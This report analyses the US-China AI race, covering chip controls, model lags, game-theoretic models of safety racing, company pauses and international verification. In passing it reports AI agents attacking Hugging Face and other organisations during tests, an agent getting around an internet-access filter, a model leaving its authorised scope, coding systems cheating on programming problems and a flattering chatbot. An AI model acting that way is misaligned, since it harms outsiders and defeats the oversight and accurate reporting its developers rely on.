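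On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more than statistical error does. In a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the unpublished tests deserve more weight. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it is part of a government that promotes American AI, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw any scores.

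Caixin Global (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that the best Chinese and American models are only 2.7% apart. That is compatible with a lag of several months, because two models can both score close to 100% on an easy test even if only one would pass a harder test.

The gap is also hard to measure because developers release models at intervals, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the lag is measured from the January model, which it beats, but three months behind if it is measured from the June model, which it does not match. A straight line between the two American scores gives five and a half months. Two studies may therefore differ by two or three months only because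 they measure the lag differently.

The gap may have narrowed. Clark notes that the British researchers found open-weight models closer to the frontier in cybersecurity this year. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though not all of the open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, outperformed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's cyber ability rests on a single test with 41 tasks.

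### Why models are closer than chips

Seven months is a surprisingly short lag for a country with so much less compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a model of a given ability by a factor *g* each year. A developer with 1/*R* of the leader's compute could then match the leader's present model after:

years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs count. If *g* is 4, as Amodei guesses, the formula gives a lag of 17 months. It would give a lag of seven months if American developers had only 2.2 times as much compute to train with as Chinese developers.

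Part of the explanation is that no American developer has the whole country's compute. OpenAI used roughly half of its chips for research in 2025, and that half was smaller than China's total. Chinese developers also have to share, but a country with a seventh of the chips can still assemble one large project. Chinese companies also rent chips that the customs count leaves out, and some of these are better than any they can buy.

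Chinese developers also learn from American models through published research and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, by training their own models on Claude's answers. The Decoder suggests that such imitation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at exploiting software flaws. American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers probably learns little about how to carry them out.

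Scarcity has also made efficiency more valuable. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Prices also depend on how much profit a company wants, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each model needs.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping chips from China, calls compute the most important ingredient in AI development. The model gap alone only weakly supports that claim. The compute shortage shows more clearly in how many customers Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much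 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, though low prices and a poorer home market must account for some of the difference.

### What Chinese developers say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. At the AGI-Next summit a month later, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He complained that serving customers used up most of his team's chips, while American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

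A chip shortage is a convenient explanation for a company whose model has fallen behind, but DeepSeek gained nothing obvious by describing a weakness in its own product. Liang's complaint also contradicted Beijing's message that China can do without American technology.

Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to compute and capital had helped push China's AI industry towards efficient models, wide adoption and robots. If he is right, the controls changed what Chinese companies try to do as well as how fast they do it, though more chips alone would not have removed the shortage of capital.

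The chips developers choose are better evidence than their complaints. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek would use them to serve customers and had no current plans to train on them. Outlook Business adds that DeepSeek wants more chips but that component shortages limit what Huawei can deliver. The report that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips came in November.

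That same month Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim is disputed. If it is true, the companies may have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Either way, the controls would have failed to keep the best chips away from China's leading developers. It would also show that these developers still preferred American chips to Huawei's, so stricter enforcement could hurt the developers.

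### What the controls have cost

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, now says its share has fallen to zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, much less than Huang's figure of $50 billion. That $50 billion is about a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

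The controls may also have given China a better chip industry. Huawei had three chip plants under construction whose combined capacity would exceed SMIC's on comparable lines, according to a Financial Times report cited by Geopolitechs. Epoch AI accepts Huang's point that developers who have to use Ascend chips could help Huawei improve its software. The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Huawei can't meet even domestic demand because equipment controls limit production. That argument is convincing for now, but it weakens as the new plants open.

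Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of fine lithography by stacking layers of circuits. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, although Besi has Chinese customers other than Huawei.

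Closing such gaps requires help from allies, whose companies would lose sales. Epoch AI's list of stacking equipment includes a type of etching tool for which Lam Research, an American company, faces controls and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, does not. Washington must either let Tokyo Electron take the business or press Japan to give it up. The November 2026 rule also caused a dispute with countries that host data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry promised not to let anyone use the country to evade export controls, as ETV Bharat reports, but the rule still favours American operators there over Malaysian ones.

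### How much time the controls have bought

The controls have probably slowed China, though they have delayed its models less than its growth in compute. Suppose China would have twice as much compute without the controls, in line with the rough estimate from Huang's $50 billion. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, China would reach that level nine months late. Its models would be delayed less because better methods reduce the compute needed for the same results. If that requirement falls fourfold a year, the two trends together are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year, and losing half its compute would set China's models back by about four months.

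| China's compute without the controls | Delay in compute | Delay in models |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the present amount | 9 months | 4 months |
| Four times the present amount | 18 months | 7 months |

Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. The controls cannot have delayed them by more than that unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States. Some of the gap would probably exist anyway, since American companies had more money and an early start. Four months is therefore a better guess for the delay than seven, though it could easily be two.

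The delay in making chips is much longer, with Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia. Part of that gap existed before 2022, but without better chipmaking machines Huawei's partners cannot close it just by copying. The gap will matter more in 2028 than it does now if AI progress continues to depend on building ever larger data centres, and less if the important advances come from methods that anyone can copy.

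The November 2026 rule will be the nearest thing to an experiment on the controls. It gives data centres with large Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get licences. China rents somewhere between a fifth and a third of its compute. If it loses that capacity and its models fall further behind over the following year, the case for controls will be stronger. If the gap stays the same even though renting and smuggling have actually declined, compute must matter less than supporters of controls believe.

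DeepSeek's V5 will be another test. If it is trained on Huawei chips and comes within a few months of the frontier on unpublished tests, it would show that China can do without Nvidia for at least one large project. Huawei would still have to make enough chips for everyone else, and CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory will be the main indicator of whether it can. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei already assumes that this output, measured in wafers per month, will grow twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028.

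## Does competition make developers take more risks?

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. People who want the United States to keep this lead hope that American developers will use some of that time for safety. But a developer will slow down only if it expects no rival to pass it in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and any of them could lose its place to another American company within weeks.

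Several researchers have built mathematical models of how competition affects developers' caution. The models leave out most of what happens inside real companies, but they help explain why competition can make developers reckless in some conditions and not others.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

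A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works. The other teams then get 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much they mind losing. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The rival can make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, and it wins if its own safety is just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the rival's payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

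*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *es* > Δ, so the leader is safe from overtaking only up to

*s* = Δ/*e*

If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win. This matches the formula in the paper. For a lead of 0.2, it gives:

| How much the rival minds losing (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

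In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the rival, while staying behind would be worth 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4, the rival gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, but it gives up more than half of its safety to keep the rival from overtaking.

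These percentages are not forecasts, because they assume that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, that the higher score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The relationship between the variables is more useful than the numbers. When the leader is below full safety, halving its lead or doubling the rival's enmity halves the leader's safety.

### What teams know, and how many there are

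Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
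|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing, because a team then cannot tell whether it needs to take risks to win. Cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning slightly, but also adds danger in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong teams can be careful, so the danger is greatest when even the best team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends mostly on the gap between the top two, so two excellent teams may take enormous risks if they are evenly matched.

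Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but their formulas only partly support this. In the third row of the table, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, because neither team minds losing very much and the weaker one gives up when it can see the gap.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

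The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge. Aschenbrenner's government project would merge American companies' teams, but it would still have a Chinese rival.

### When the better team can lose

In practice the more capable team sometimes loses through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

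1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5, and 98% if *m* is 20.

States gain more from cutting safety in a more decisive race, so such races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to take risks, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. In the paper's main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy if decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer if it is below 6. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety is less rewarding, so evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. States that cannot see their rivals' capabilities change their behaviour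 less, and the weak ones keep taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take, and the United States raced ahead. Physicists carried out the first test in 1945 even though some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

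The missile race of the late 1950s is a less convincing example. The United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This shows how secrecy can speed up a race, but it doesn't show that the race made each missile less safe.

The result complicates Sarah Kreps's case for openness about progress towards AGI. Publishing test scores might stop governments from starting a war over a misunderstanding, but it could also make an accident more likely if rivals are close and the next step is clear. Openness would be safer while everyone is still unsure which methods will work.

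Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The states' safety can fall by half in the extreme case, where both states' tests matter equally, each state considers losing as bad as a disaster, and neither knows its own or its rival's capabilities. This version seems closer to how AI development works. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the damage didn't depend on any developer winning.

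### Why safer technology can lead to more danger

The earlier models treat the race as a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race but also makes a disaster more likely. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait that the earlier models leave out.

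Close races are not always the most dangerous. If the state that is behind doesn't much mind losing, or has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. But if it hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning, it will gamble on technology it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare a state in this position to a runner who is close enough to win only by cutting a corner. If that state then catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the danger falls.

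*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the paper for the dangers of closely matched rivals but omits the other half of its result, which matters for chip controls. In this model, controls might reduce the danger if they keep China hopelessly behind, but could increase it if they keep China slightly behind and desperate.

Safety research can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity, the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. Both states can hold back from using the powerful version until they have mastered it if its risk is above about 20%, but they always use it if its risk is below about 17%. If researchers reduce that risk from 25% to 15%, both states switch to the powerful version, and the risk of each attempt rises from 5% to 15%.

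Three assumptions produce this result: the states have a safer version available, they notice the improvement, and the improvement is too small to offset their change in behaviour. Once states are already using the most powerful version, any further improvement reduces the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help rivals on better terms. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back small improvements until they have a large one, or work on making weaker versions safer so that states will prefer those.

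Keeping small safety improvements to themselves would be risky for AI companies. A company that does this has to be confident that other developers would hold back their models without the improvement, but many already release their strongest models quickly.

### A close rival or a feared one

The formula Δ/*e* also helps separate pressure from China and pressure from domestic rivals. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if enmity varies, the leader has to worry most about the rival with the lowest Δ/*e*.

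If an American competitor were 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.2, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.5. A Chinese competitor that was 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 would limit it to 0.4, so it would matter more despite being four times as far behind. If the American competitor's enmity rose to 0.3, its limit would fall to 0.33 and it would matter more than the Chinese one. Two American companies may trust each other's intentions, but each needs customers and investors to pay for its chips, so each may still care a great deal about losing.

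Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, attributes the corner-cutting he sees today to competition between companies. He says developers' published reports usually describe a few days to a few weeks of outside testing, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months to test it.

Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods could explain some of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from Anthropic and others cheated on programming problems. These examples are suggestive, but they do not show that faults have become more common for a given amount of use. Far more people now use these models, so users would find more faults even if companies were as careful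 as before.

Brundage expects the consequences to get worse as models become more capable and governments use them for national security. A model that cheats while guarding a military network could do much more harm than one that cheats on a programming exercise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Brundage also noted in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did so. Anthropic went further with a rewritten safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

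Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because it makes a pause depend on the size of the lead. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Amodei has long argued that a lead over China would give democracies time to be careful, and his company's policy now applies the same reasoning to the company.

The competitors that excuse Anthropic from pausing are probably American, since OpenAI and Google were roughly level with it while Chinese models were months behind. If Anthropic had only Chinese competitors, it could more plausibly claim a significant lead and would have less reason to give up its pledge. With the new policy, Anthropic is at least honest about what it would do. It might have broken an unconditional promise to pause the first time keeping it was difficult.

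People mention China more often when discussing regulation. David Sacks warned that unnecessary rules would let China win, and opponents of California's 2024 safety bill made the same argument. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, calls this American technology companies' main argument against regulation. It adds that if China can copy or steal every major breakthrough, a permanent race to build more powerful AI invites disaster.

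A law that bound every American developer would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, so the main remaining objection to it would be foreign competition. That helps explain why companies and officials talk about China when they oppose a law, even if a company that rushes out a model is mostly trying to beat its American rivals. It may also explain why OpenAI, according to Reuters, called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, since a company can accept rules more easily if its domestic rivals have to follow them too.

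How much a safety law would reduce the American lead over China depends on what the law requires. If it added a month of testing before every release but training continued in the meantime, each American model would come out a month later than planned, and a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to six. The delay would not grow with each new model. A rule that stopped training, or greatly reduced the money available for it, could shrink the lead much more.

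### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers sometimes stop work voluntarily despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the later ones.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
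|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of trial-and-error training for deployment; its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
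| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Reports differ on what caused the September pause. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

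These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic models. OpenAI gave up training time on its best systems, and Anthropic stopped some of its work even though its new policy no longer required it to pause unless it had a significant lead. But the August pauses were short and came after the companies' models had attacked outsiders. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

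Two weeks is also only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, so fear of China can hardly explain why a pause would have to be that short. Competition from a closely matched American rival is a better explanation, though the companies may have decided that two weeks was enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both had embarrassing incidents and paused some work within weeks of each other, which probably made pausing easier because neither had to stop while the other carried on as normal.

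OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned product over what it found in its own tests, before any customer had used it. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for its agents' behaviour, and another public failure could have harmed it more than a missed release, so a developer with a cleaner record might have released the model.

### Does caution put a developer behind?

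Incidents are expensive for the companies that cause them, so even a selfish developer has a reason to be cautious. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies this argument to whole countries. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal consequence of using the technology, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into systems that are already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. Agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

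Jackson compares the race to advanced AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. The winner of the sprint starts to benefit first but also starts to incur accident costs. In his illustration, a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower than the winner's eventually pulls ahead.

How long that takes depends on how costly accidents are. If *c* is the share of the winner's yearly benefits that it loses to accidents, and the runner-up starts *T* years later, the runner-up overtakes after

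*T* × (1 − 0.95*c*) ÷ 0.05*c* years

With a two-year head start, the winner would stay ahead for about six years if accidents wiped out 90% of its benefits from AI, 42 years if they wiped out half, and more than 350 years if they wiped out a tenth. Being slightly more careful therefore decides the competition only if accidents do nearly as much harm as AI does good. A country that expects smaller losses could still reasonably rush.

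Jackson says his scenarios are hypothetical, but he makes a fair complaint about the American, Chinese and European government plans. All three discuss AI risks, yet none treats managing those risks well as a way to gain an advantage over other countries.

Self-interest does less to limit risk-taking when the damage spreads to other countries. In Jackson's worst scenarios, accidents cross borders, so careful countries suffer from others' mistakes and careless ones escape part of the harm from their own. In another version of their model, Stafford and colleagues find that competition can make a state reckless even when only the state that deploys a technology suffers. They cite the American military's hurried move to more advanced aircraft during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

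### Calls to pace the frontier, and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

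Amodei proposes coordination within the industry to address the rivalry among American companies, and international cooperation to address the rivalry with China. But the only step that ANI reported the two companies promising to take was the one that would set them back least in the race, because an evaluator can work inside a company without slowing it down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

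That is not necessarily hypocrisy. If Anthropic alone had held the model back, its competitors would have had the market to themselves, and Amodei wants the industry to solve that problem together. Still, the leading companies could use a shared limit on the pace of development to protect their position against newcomers, so their support for one does not prove good faith. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is somewhat better evidence of good faith, because employees who own shares in an AI company could lose money if it slowed down.

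Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. On 15 September he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public two weeks later, partly supports him. Both cases show that a company can act alone when it finds a serious fault, but not that companies spend enough time looking for faults. Competition may do more harm to that search, since outsiders rarely find out when a company has not run a test.

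President Trump was more dismissive. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary White House accord with the companies, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

Trump could have helped with the problem Amodei described, because a national rule would apply to every American developer at once. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Without a national rule, companies that want a common pace have to agree on it among themselves. They then face the same prisoner's dilemma as rival states, since the first company to break the agreement could gain customers from those that kept it.

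## Could limits on the race be agreed and checked?

A US rule could stop American companies from racing one another, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Binding both would take an agreement between the two governments. In 2026 they began to talk about the risks of AI, but not yet about limits on it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings mostly produced trade agreements, along with a promise to communicate better about AI risks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). US and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

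During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both confirmed this and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The fact sheet states that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, however, said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

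The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention weapons or armed forces.

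The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's version also leaves the main question open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation and let AI choose the targets. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower but much clearer, because a nuclear launch is a single, rare decision.

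At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Later that week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The two remarks are consistent if Trump would accept governments regulating their own companies and sharing information, but not an international body with power over American companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took that position in September, when he said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

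There is little sign so far that the US-China dialogue on AI has produced results. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The next round was due that month, but Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen mentions no outcome from it. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. As of early December, their next chance to announce something was the G20 summit in Miami.

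### Incident notices and shared research

An incident channel is the least demanding of the arrangements under discussion, but it would still take preparation. Paul Triolo, the critic of chip controls, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and they would need technical staff to handle them. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the US has no general federal requirement.

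Triolo expects that a notice would be required if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's version would have required notifying Beijing, and Chan's might not have. Excluding such a break-in would be odd, since it is the kind of incident most likely to look like a deliberate attack.

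A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

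Rival states could go further and share safety research. The usual objection is that this could help a rival build better AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare research fields by how much cooperation could advance dangerous abilities or reveal secrets. They find that verification research, which develops ways to check that parties keep an agreement, may be suitable. Working on it together would also help because neither government would trust inspection equipment that the other had designed alone.

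### Proposals that would limit development

Incident notices and joint research do not limit what anyone builds. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control would fail for AI because military and civilian systems are too alike. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal too many military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. This might make a crisis easier to interpret, but it would do little to slow a race to AGI, because commercial developers train the most capable models.

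In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion is starting. When the sign appeared, the United States would pause frontier AI development for about a month and host a convention to write treaties on what the explosion would bring. The US government would enforce the pause on its own companies, and any lasting limits would depend on the treaties.

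A month would reduce the United States' average lead in models by about a seventh, a loss it could accept. But a month is very little time to write treaties. The United Nations conference that produced the Law of the Sea convention lasted nine years. The plan would probably work only if diplomats had drafted most of the texts beforehand.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a longer slowdown in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His Plan A is an international agreement strong enough to end most of the racing and slow development for perhaps ten years, while researchers work on safety and security. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the same name for its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

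The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, has drafted the articles of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law counts a model as frontier. It would monitor smaller runs, and owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s to a monitored site.

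The limit of 16 H100s follows from the cap of 10²⁴ operations, though it seems extremely strict. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the cap, so a cluster that small could hardly reach it unnoticed. People could still use today's AI models.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Members would enforce the agreement themselves, if necessary by disabling a violator's AI facilities. MAIM relies on a similar threat, but here the parties would have agreed beforehand on what would trigger it. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence without the risk of catastrophe, and somebody would have to judge when that was. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

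### How inspectors could check

Any of these limits would need several kinds of checks, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The main methods are at very different stages:

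| Method | What it could show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory | How many chips exist | Possible with access to factories and their records |
| Confirming location | Whether chips have moved | Basic software exists, but tamper-proof versions do not |
| Inspecting data centres | What hardware is inside | Possible if the host agrees |
| Reading power use | How large and busy a site is | Possible with meters, and roughly by satellite |
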